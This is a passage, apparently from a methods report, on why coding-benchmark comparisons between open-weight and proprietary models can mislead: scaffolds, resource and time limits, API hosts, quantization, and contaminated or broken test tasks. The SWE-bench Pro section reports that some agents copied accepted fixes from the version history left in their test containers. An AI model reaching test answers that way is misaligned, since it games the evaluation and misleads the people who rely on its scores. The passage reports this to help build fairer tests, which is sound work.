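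An older example supports this. Brand and Denain found in 2025 that some models often could not call the tools in their scaffold, which made the run fail. The open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 resolved 33% of issues in their setup. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for the same model with Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed steps for finding, fixing and checking a bug. GPT-4o also scored higher with Agentless than with SWE-agent, but only by about 10 points.

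*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It tested models on rebuilding Python libraries in JavaScript, first with a basic version of OpenHands and then with mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Kind | Basic OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 51.5% | 54.7% | 3.2 |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 27.5% | 45.5% | 18.1 |
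| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 26.1% | 43.8% | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 29.0% | 44.2% | 15.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open-weight | 31.3% | 33.8% | 2.5 |

Claude's lead over DeepSeek V3.1 shrank from 25 points to 11. But Kimi-K2.5 gained even less than Claude, and one proprietary model cannot represent the whole group. Extra testing and repair could also make up for the weaker scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues added two rounds, DeepSeek V3.1 reached 42.9% in OpenHands, almost the same as its score in mini-SWE-agent without them.

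In SWE-Nexus, by contrast, the difference between a model's best and worst scaffold averaged 5.6 points for the proprietary models and 3.9 for the open-weight ones. In CAIS's test, the scores of GPT-5.4 mini and nano fell far more than GPT-5.4's in the simpler scaffold, although all three are proprietary. How much a model's score depends on the scaffold therefore seems to have more to do with the model's strength and its familiarity with the tools than with whether its weights are public.

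This kind of handicap can be hard to notice in a benchmark that has only one scaffold. According to Epoch AI, AlgoTune has 154 tasks in which a model must write a faster version of a reference program, such as one that compresses a file. Its scaffold lets the model edit, time and check its code within a fixed budget, then keeps the fastest correct version. A model that spends half its budget on badly formatted commands has less left for improving the code, and its low score looks like poor skill at optimization. Counting each model's rejected commands would expose the problem, and running a sample of the tasks in another scaffold would show how much it affects the score.

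### Machine resources and time limits

The scaffold runs the model's commands on a machine, usually inside a container that limits memory and processing power. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, measures how these limits affect scores. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, at six resource levels. The strictest level stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit.

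Success rates were 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest limit. Up to three times the recommended resources, the additional resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, scores rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, because the model could now use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy tests.

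Resource limits can therefore favour one model over another. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data science packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the calculations using only Python's standard library, which worked even with little memory. Anthropic saw the same overall pattern in several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

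The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. It advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. This matters when a researcher compares an open-weight model run on a small machine with a proprietary model's published score, since the vendor may have used a larger machine. Even in the same product, CAIS measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4 and OpenAI reported 57.7%. Machine resources are one possible reason for the difference.

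When runs have a time limit, results also depend on how fast the host serves the model. In Vals AI's tests, the open-weight GLM 5.3 Flash averaged 64 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3. At that speed, Dan and colleagues' 50-minute limit would have cut off many of GLM 5.3 Flash's runs, although the model resolved 92% of the issues when given enough time. A run that reaches the limit can still succeed if the patch is already finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of Dan and colleagues' tasks and passed 65 of them.

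Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose the resources for version 4.0, which gives every task eight hours. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. A researcher comparing models rather than services can choose time and memory limits the same way as token limits, by raising them on a sample of tasks until no model's score improves.

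## Which model an API actually serves

GLM 5.3 Flash could have failed tasks under a time limit because its host was slow. A host can also change a model's answers through its software, token limits and precision, and these may differ between two papers that test "gpt-oss-120b" with the same weights. Papers that test "GPT-4o" may have used different weights as well.

### Names, snapshots and retirement

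The owner of a proprietary model usually offers it under two kinds of name. A dated name such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 refers to one snapshot, here from January 2024. The plain name gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to whichever snapshot OpenAI had chosen at the time, so a script that used it could switch models without being edited. If a paper gives only the plain name, readers need the dates of the runs to work out which snapshot it tested.

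Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, other teams will be able to rerun only the open-weight part of any comparison that included them.

A snapshot fixes the weights but not the software and hardware that run them. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it disclosed that bugs had degraded some of Claude's replies between August and early September 2025. A researcher who tested Claude in those weeks could have used the right snapshot and still recorded a score that was too low.

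The fingerprint in OpenAI's replies is of limited help in identifying the model served. According to tianpan.co's *the deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), OpenAI promises in its documentation only that outputs "will mostly be identical" when the fingerprint, seed and settings all match. Outputs can still differ partly because hosts process several users' requests together, and batch size affects rounding. Many large models send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different one and change the rest of the reply.

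Resellers may also substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study of unofficial APIs, found one that charged OpenAI's price for "GPT-5" but returned replies that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Identifying a model from its replies can give the wrong answer, but researchers can avoid having to do so by buying access from the model's owner or a licensed host.

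### One set of weights, many hosts

Open-weight models have far more hosts than proprietary ones. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025, with different speeds, context windows and error handling. The researchers work for a service that routes requests between hosts, so they have an interest in finding such differences. They did not test whether the answers were equally good.

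In December 2025, Epoch AI tested answers from gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, and from GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 Instruct. Each model answered the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond four times on each of many hosts, with everything else held constant. If a request still failed after three retries, the software counted it as a wrong answer.

Scores differed between hosts for every model, and Epoch AI traced many of the losses to specific faults:

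| Fault | Hosts affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Fireworks, Parasail, DeepInfra and others, mainly for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | Refused requests counted as wrong |
| Empty or broken-off replies below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter | No usable answer |
| Lower token limits than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendli, Cerebras | Reasoning cut short |
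| Reasoning effort not passed on | Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, for gpt-oss-120b | Same performance at low, medium and high effort |

A few replies also timed out after ten minutes or repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. Epoch AI dropped some hosts because they allowed too few tokens for these questions, on which gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000.

Counting errors as wrong answers is reasonable for judging a service, but it can badly understate a model's ability. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a score. Small score gaps between hosts also mean little on this test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. The list of faults is therefore better evidence than the exact scores.

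The experiment used science questions, so it does not measure how much a host changes coding scores. Host problems may well hurt agents' scores more, because agents send many requests per task. If 1% of requests fail and the scaffold doesn't retry them, about 39% of 50-request runs will have at least one failure.

Epoch AI also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Hosts tend to fix bugs in the months after a release, so a researcher who tests an open-weight model in its first week may get worse results than they would later.

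The format of the API request can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a report from MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, with MiniMax's own API format than with the widely used OpenAI-style one. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format. Using the same format for every model can handicap one whose host supports that format poorly, even though the settings appear matched.

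For labelling tasks, repeatability may matter as much as accuracy. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used eight models and 33 hosts through OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each at temperature zero. The share of sentences that got the same label every time ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within individual hosts, so choosing one host would not have removed it. The labels never changed on the researchers' own hardware. Classifying issue reports is a similar task, though the figures could differ.

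### Inference software and template faults

A researcher who downloads the weights still has to choose a program to run them. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five open-weight models in six programs, including Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama. It used the same 16-bit weights, hardware and chat templates, with temperature at zero. On LiveCodeBench, each model's scores in its best and worst programs differed by 2.6 to 5.7 points.

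The largest gap, 16.6 points, was in school mathematics. A small DeepSeek R1 model scored 78.5% in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, and most of the difference came from two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to the formatted prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely if it has already appeared. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

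Code often repeats variable names and brackets, so a repetition penalty could plausibly make generated code worse too. Ollama did give the lowest LiveCodeBench score for four of the five models, but Pape and colleagues traced the causes only on mathematics and science questions.

Even with the defaults corrected, differences in rounding moved some scores by a few points, in no consistent direction. But in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as in Transformers. The choice of program matters mostly when two models already have similar scores.

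### How quantization works

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a little extra. A simple method divides the weights into groups and gives each group a scale equal to the largest absolute value of its weights divided by 7. The software divides each weight by its group's scale and rounds the result to a whole number between −7 and 7. To use the weight, it multiplies that number by the scale.

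A group of four weights, 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, has a scale of 0.1. Adding a weight of 2.80 raises the scale to 0.4.

| Original weight | Stored at scale 0.1 | Recovered | Stored at scale 0.4 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.80 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: 0.55 | | 0.50 | | 0.40 |

One large weight makes the rounding of the other weights in its group much coarser. With smaller groups, each large weight affects fewer others, but more scales are needed. Better methods reduce the error in other ways. GPTQ, for example, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error from those it has.

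### Does lower precision lower coding scores?

Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually doesn't lower its score by much, but the loss depends on the method, so "4-bit" alone is not enough to describe a model. In *Quantize with Confidence?*, Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026) applied six 4-bit methods to two older code models with 7 billion weights each. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 41% at full precision, 41% with three of the methods, and 40%, 39% and 32% with the others. The lowest score came from QuIP#, which also cut CodeLlama's score from 23% to 12%.

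*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four models as agents on 115 contest problems and found no statistically significant loss from quantization. However, all six quantized Qwen versions scored 0.6 to 3.2 points lower, and the models solved so few problems that the test could easily have missed a small loss.

Quantization can also change how a model solves problems while barely changing its score. Over three rounds of the problems, the smallest Qwen model solved 17 without running any code and 10 after running some. When quantized with AWQ, a 4-bit method, it solved none without running code and 25 after running some. In a scaffold that allowed only one attempt, the same quantization might have lowered the score sharply.

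Results for a converted version of the much larger Kimi K3 are more reassuring. VESSL AI changed the format of most of the model's weights and used groups of 128 weights instead of 32. On the four benchmarks in vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, the converted model scored within two standard errors of the published results. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it scored 56.9%, compared with the published 58.7%, with a margin of ±5.8 points.

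That margin leaves room for a real loss of several points. VESSL AI was also testing its own conversion, and it used different testing software from that used for the published scores. More importantly, Kimi K3 was already a 4-bit model, which Moonshot had trained to work at that precision. The result shows that one 4-bit format can replace another with little loss in score, but it doesn't show that 16-bit models lose nothing at 4 bits. Because the original is a 4-bit model, a host advertising Kimi K3 in 4 bits has not necessarily degraded it. The same is true of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with most of its weights in a 4-bit format.

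### A statistical test for hosts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check whether a host serves the model it advertises. The researcher sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each at temperature 1. The similarity of two replies, s, is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test then computes

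D = s(reference, reference) + s(host, host) − 2 × s(reference, host)

where each s is an average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. Suppose the reference produces "i+1" and "i+2", and the host produces "n-1" and "n-2". The two reference replies match in two positions, and so do the two host replies. A reference reply and a host reply match in half a position on average, so D is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero on average.

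To test whether D is larger than chance would produce, the researcher can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times, recalculating D after each shuffle. If the real D exceeds nearly all of the shuffled values, the host is probably serving something different.

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints run by nine companies, with each endpoint serving one Llama model. They found that 11 endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. They counted an endpoint as different only if it matched neither the full-precision nor the 16-bit version. On HumanEval prompts, 5 of 15 endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

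A failed test doesn't show what the host changed, or whether the change made the answers worse. Larger differences were only moderately associated with larger gaps in HumanEval accuracy. A pass doesn't rule out a change either. In simulations with Llama-3.1 8B, the test detected a 4-bit version every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also found that the chance of detecting lower precision depends on the model and the prompts.

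Outsiders have no trusted copy of a proprietary model to compare with an API's replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead uses the owner's official API as the reference, which can expose a dishonest reseller but not a change by the owner. Comparing current replies with saved ones from the same API can reveal such a change.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, built a more practical test after users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. Many of these cases involved wrong sampling settings, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the test, called the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot released alongside Kimi K2.6.

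The verifier first checks that the host enforces the required temperature, top-p and other settings. A host that fails goes no further. The remaining tests each target a likely fault:

- OCRBench, which involves reading text in images, takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
- MMMU Pro checks how the host prepares images for the model.
- AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, allows replies of up to 98,304 tokens, which can expose memory bugs and quantization damage that short answers hide.
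- A tool-calling test measures whether the model calls tools when it should and whether the calls have the right format.
- SWE-bench tests a complete coding agent, but Moonshot hasn't released this part because it depends on a sandbox.

The host's scores should match those of Moonshot's API, such as 98.4% on AIME. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each, which is reasonable for a hosting company but a lot for a researcher working on one paper. The settings check and the tool-calling test are the most useful parts for a coding study.

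### gpt-oss-120b across hosts

Artificial Analysis has compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b since the model's release in August 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts initially had a median score of 93.3% on AIME over 32 runs, while Azure scored 80.0% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, scored 36.7%. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure's older version of vLLM ignored the effort setting, so requests for high effort ran at medium. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. A paper that requested high effort on Azure before the fix would have reported a medium-effort score as a high-effort one.

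In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a broader index that covers tool calling, hard academic questions and long documents. The index expresses each host's score as a percentage of what the same weights score on Artificial Analysis's own servers. In the tool-calling test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so large differences aren't inevitable.

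By autumn, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts, which scored between 78% and 104% of the reference accuracy. Accuracy was largely unrelated to reliability. DeepInfra failed 31.6% of requests but reached 98% of the reference accuracy, while Google's service failed none and reached 78%. Price did not predict accuracy either, since the cheapest host, CoreWeave, matched the reference.

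Of the 12 hosts with an accuracy score in both lists, 11 had improved since August, when Google's service scored 72% in *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*. Because the rise was so uniform, it was probably due in part to changes in the index, where two answer keys had been corrected and repeats added in the meantime.

### Which side the faults favour

Most of these faults lower scores, and most of the documented ones affect open-weight models on third-party hosts. Proprietary models are usually served by their owners or licensed partners, who have a strong incentive to get the template and settings right. If an open-weight model can solve 70% of a set of tasks and a proprietary model 65%, but faults at the open-weight model's host make a tenth of its runs fail, its score drops to 63%, below the proprietary model's.

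The bias can also favour the open-weight model. A bug like Anthropic's in 2025 lowers the proprietary score, and so does a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model. If a researcher tries five hosts and reports the one with the highest score on the study's own tasks, chance can inflate the open-weight score. Changes to how a proprietary model is served are harder for outsiders to find, so the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Such changes are one possible reason why published results from commercial models can be hard to reproduce, a problem that *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examines.

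### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | Template, precision and settings are the developer's choice | The service can change, and private code may not be allowed on it |
| Local weights with a recorded hash | Anyone can load the identical files years later | Inference software, template and launch settings |
| A named host with a check run | The host matched a reference on that day | Later changes, and faults that the check doesn't cover |

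For a new open-weight model, the developer's API is usually the best starting point. It also matches the proprietary setup, since each model then runs on its developer's servers. Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers' APIs often have weaker data security than other hosts, which may rule them out for private test sets.

Local weights are best for a result that others should be able to repeat. A hash identifies the weights, but it would not have revealed Ollama's repetition penalty, so researchers also need to record the software version and launch settings. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* is a good example. It lists the we「revision, exact software container, precision, graphics cards and every important launch option for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Hardware is the main obstacle to running models locally. Even at 4-bit precision, VESSL AI's version of Kimi K3 needs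 two servers with eight H200 cards each.

A named host is the practical choice for most other studies. The researcher can run a sample of tasks, separate from the final test, on both the host and the developer's API, and compare scores, error rates and output lengths. Output length is an easily measured warning sign. In Artificial Analysis's launch results for two of the models, the lowest-scoring hosts produced only about half as many tokens as the reference. Anyone using a gateway such as OpenRouter should also select a single host and turn off automatic switching, or the study may run on a different host from the one checked.

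A researcher can check whether a proprietary model's service changed during a study by sending it the same few dozen prompts at the start and end and comparing the replies. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the service has probably changed, and the researcher can rerun both models within the same few days.

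## Contaminated and faulty test tasks

A comparison between two models is unfair if one of them was trained on the answers, even if both run on reliable hosts with the same prompt, scaffold and limits. Suppose both would solve 60% of unfamiliar tasks, but one was trained on the fixes for a fifth of the test tasks and solves 95% of those. It scores 67%, seven points above the other model, even though their settings match.

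### Three ways to get an answer

| Route | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the task | The issue text, from training | Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a Django task from its ID alone |
| Exposure to the solution | The fix, or a description of it, from training | GPT-5.2 recalled a Django parameter that the issue did not explicitly require |
| Reachable solution | Access to the fix during the test | SWE-bench Pro's containers held each project's full version history |

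Exposure to the task during training matters least, because every model is given the issue text anyway. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The scores of two GPT models did not change, and a DeepSeek model lost two points.

Even a task written yesterday can have a reachable solution, because the problem doesn't depend on what a model was trained on. Matched settings don't prevent it either, since all the models have the same access to the fix but only some of them open it.

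### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue didn't describe.

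OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the fault rate for the whole benchmark. The engineers found faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, and the tasks they did not review may have faults too.

In Vals AI's September results, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro only 18, so they passed at least 67 and 64, respectively, of the 82 faulty tasks, which OpenAI calls extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The models may have remembered the missing details from training or guessed them from the surrounding code, and some of the tasks may be easier than OpenAI thought. But scores this high no longer provide much evidence of which model is better at fixing bugs.

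OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three other models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a corrected pattern for checking usernames, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition that another fix had added. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, although GPT-5.2 put the condition before the username lookup and the developers had put it after. These examples are convincing evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI does not say how often it found such cases, and it did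 not probe any open-weight models.

### How a faulty test changes scores and rankings

One of the faulty tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The tool ignored type hints, and a user asked for the diagrams to show them. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the project's new tests import by name.

Suppose a model writes a patch that reads the type hints correctly, in a function named `read_type_hint`, and produces the diagrams the user wanted. The test file tries to import `get_annotation` instead, so Python stops with an import error before running a single test, and the patch counts as a failure.

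Let f be the share of faulty tasks, q a model's pass rate on the sound tasks and b its pass rate on the faulty ones. The gap between models A and B is then

gap = (1 − f) × (q_A − q_B) + f × (b_A − b_B)

If neither model can pass the faulty tasks, the second part is zero. Both scores fall and the gap shrinks, but the models' order stays the same. For example, when f is 30%, a 10-point lead becomes 7 points.

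The ranking of two models can reverse when the one that does worse on the sound tasks passes more of the faulty ones. If A leads by 5 points on the sound tasks, B leads by 15 on the faulty ones, and f is 30%, then A's overall lead is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 15 = −1, which puts B one point ahead. A model would gain this way if it remembered the name `get_annotation` or happened to name functions the way the project's developers do.

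Dropping tasks can also distort scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, a common practice when some tasks wouldn't run reliably. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, but on all 500 it could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July.

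OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The true figure could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

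Some of the faults can raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests" as the main problem, which could let an incomplete fix pass. Other tasks have misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two. A model would fail that task by following the instructions but could pass if it had memorized the original code.

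Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. Other researchers therefore can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate their scores. They could use the 642 repaired tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 instead.

Models could also look up solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks during testing. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, found the accepted fixes in the version history inside the test containers. Datacurve had an interest in finding faults, but Artificial Analysis also found that some models had copied solutions from the history. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own tests, but warns that models may still have other ways to reach the solutions.

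In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The leak is only one possible reason for the change, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks. The current version of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, uses neither benchmark.

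### Which kind of model benefits?

Developers of proprietary and open-weight models usually keep their training data secret, and both can draw on the same public code. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, searched The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, for the projects behind six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than 85% of them.

Chen and colleagues measured how much models depend on familiar code. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code near each bug, while leaving the bug in place.

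| Model | Kind | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Proprietary | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Proprietary | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Proprietary | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open-weight | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |

DeepSeek lost the least, so the original tasks understated its lead over the two GPT models. But it is the only open-weight model in the test. It may also have lost less because it explored more, taking about 100 actions per disguised task compared with 20 for GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini's loss isn't comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

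Some of the loss may not come from contamination. A model that knows Django well has a legitimate advantage when it works on Django, and renaming everything removes that advantage too. On 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4 mini's release, the disguise did not change the model's score. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks inherently harder, but the model solved only 19 of the 110, so its score had little room to fall.

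Wu and colleagues' results point slightly the other way. They tested whether a model could complete rare snippets from a project, which would suggest that its developer had trained it on that project. They then checked whether the fixed code was still there on the date the model's training data ends. On 128 Java tasks in the same scaffold, DeepSeek-R1 resolved 29 and OpenAI's o1 resolved 27. On the tasks that seemed clean for each model, DeepSeek-R1 resolved 9 of 58 (15.5%) and o1 resolved 13 of 71 (18.3%).

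A two-task lead is easy to reverse, and the clean sets differ because the models have different cutoff dates. The proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as much of its score in that scaffold as DeepSeek-R1 did. The two studies give no good reason to expect contamination to favour one kind of model consistently.

### What outsiders can check

With downloaded weights, a researcher can measure how strongly a model expects a known fix. For a text of n tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

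NLL = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A model assigns a high probability to each correct token in text it has memorized. It also does this for simple code, so a researcher checking for memorization needs to compare the fix with similar code written after the model's training cutoff.

*ASAD* (2026), a paper on debugging agents, cites measurements of this kind on Defects4J, an old set of Java bugs. The results for Llama 3 and Mistral models were similar to those for unseen code. The paper also takes its own best repair rate, 32.5%, as evidence against memorization, but a model that had memorized a tenth of the fixes could still score that low.

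*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) notes that most proprietary models' APIs don't return the probabilities that probability-based contamination tests need. Researchers can still examine the text of the replies. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares passing patches with the reference fixes and finds too little similarity to suggest word-for-word copying. This comparison would miss a model that remembered the idea of a fix and wrote its own version.

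Developers can check for contamination much more thoroughly than outsiders, since they can search their own training data. Anthropic screened three SWE-bench test sets for memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. Outsiders can search training data only for the few models whose data is public.

### Private tests

An unpublished benchmark can't have leaked into training data from the public web. But testing a proprietary model means sending the tasks to its host, and an agent may also send large parts of the project. Researchers should check the host's terms before the first run to see whether it keeps this material or trains on it. If they run an open-weight model on their own machine, the tasks and project files stay there.

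The danger is mainly to later comparisons, because the model under test has already finished training. A successor trained on the logs gains an advantage over open-weight models whose makers never received the tasks. Keeping the hidden tests and reference fixes on a local machine limits this advantage, although the logs may still contain a correct patch that the tested model wrote.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 tasks written by working engineers, but Pigott published only 24 of them. He ran the benchmark on seven models, so the proprietary models' hosts have received even the unpublished tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was in a group that scored 32% to 34%. That gap is far wider than the one at the top of SWE-bench Verified, but Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult, and Flash is DeepSeek's line of smaller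 models.

### Tests built from new tasks

Another approach is to keep collecting tasks that are newer than the models. SWE-rebench does this automatically from active Python projects on GitHub. It runs every model five times in the same simple scaffold, with the same prompts, a context window of 128,000 tokens and the sampling settings that the model's maker recommends. Its dataset now has 860 tasks.

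These are some of the results on the official SWE-rebench leaderboard for 57 tasks from February 2026:

| Model | Kind | Added to the leaderboard | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 13 February | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | Proprietary | 17 December | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 13 February | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | Proprietary | 20 March | 62.8% |
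| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 15 April | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 20 March | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 17 December | 60.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open-weight | 13 February | 54.6% |

AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes a later batch of 110 tasks from March to May, with newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

One task is worth 1.75 points here, so the first seven models are within three tasks of each other. Open-weight models as a group did not fall sharply on these newer tasks. GLM-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench's Bash Only board and stayed close to it on the new tasks. MiniMax M2.5 is the exception, since it led GPT-5.2 by 3 points on the Bash Only board but trails it by almost 10 here. It may have had more exposure to SWE-bench, or the difference may come from the scaffold, the settings or the small number of tasks.

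New tasks can still be faulty. The SWE-rebench team says that some may be unsolvable or poorly described, because no one checks each task by hand before adding it. For some tasks, the team now gives the model the names of the functions that the tests call, which would have prevented the `get_annotation` problem.

### Unequal cutoff dates

A task can be created after one model's release but before another's. For example, the February tasks are newer than the GPT-5.2 snapshot of 11 December 2025 but older than the GPT-5.4 snapshot of 5 March 2026. The leaderboard marks a result in red if it includes tasks created before the model's release.

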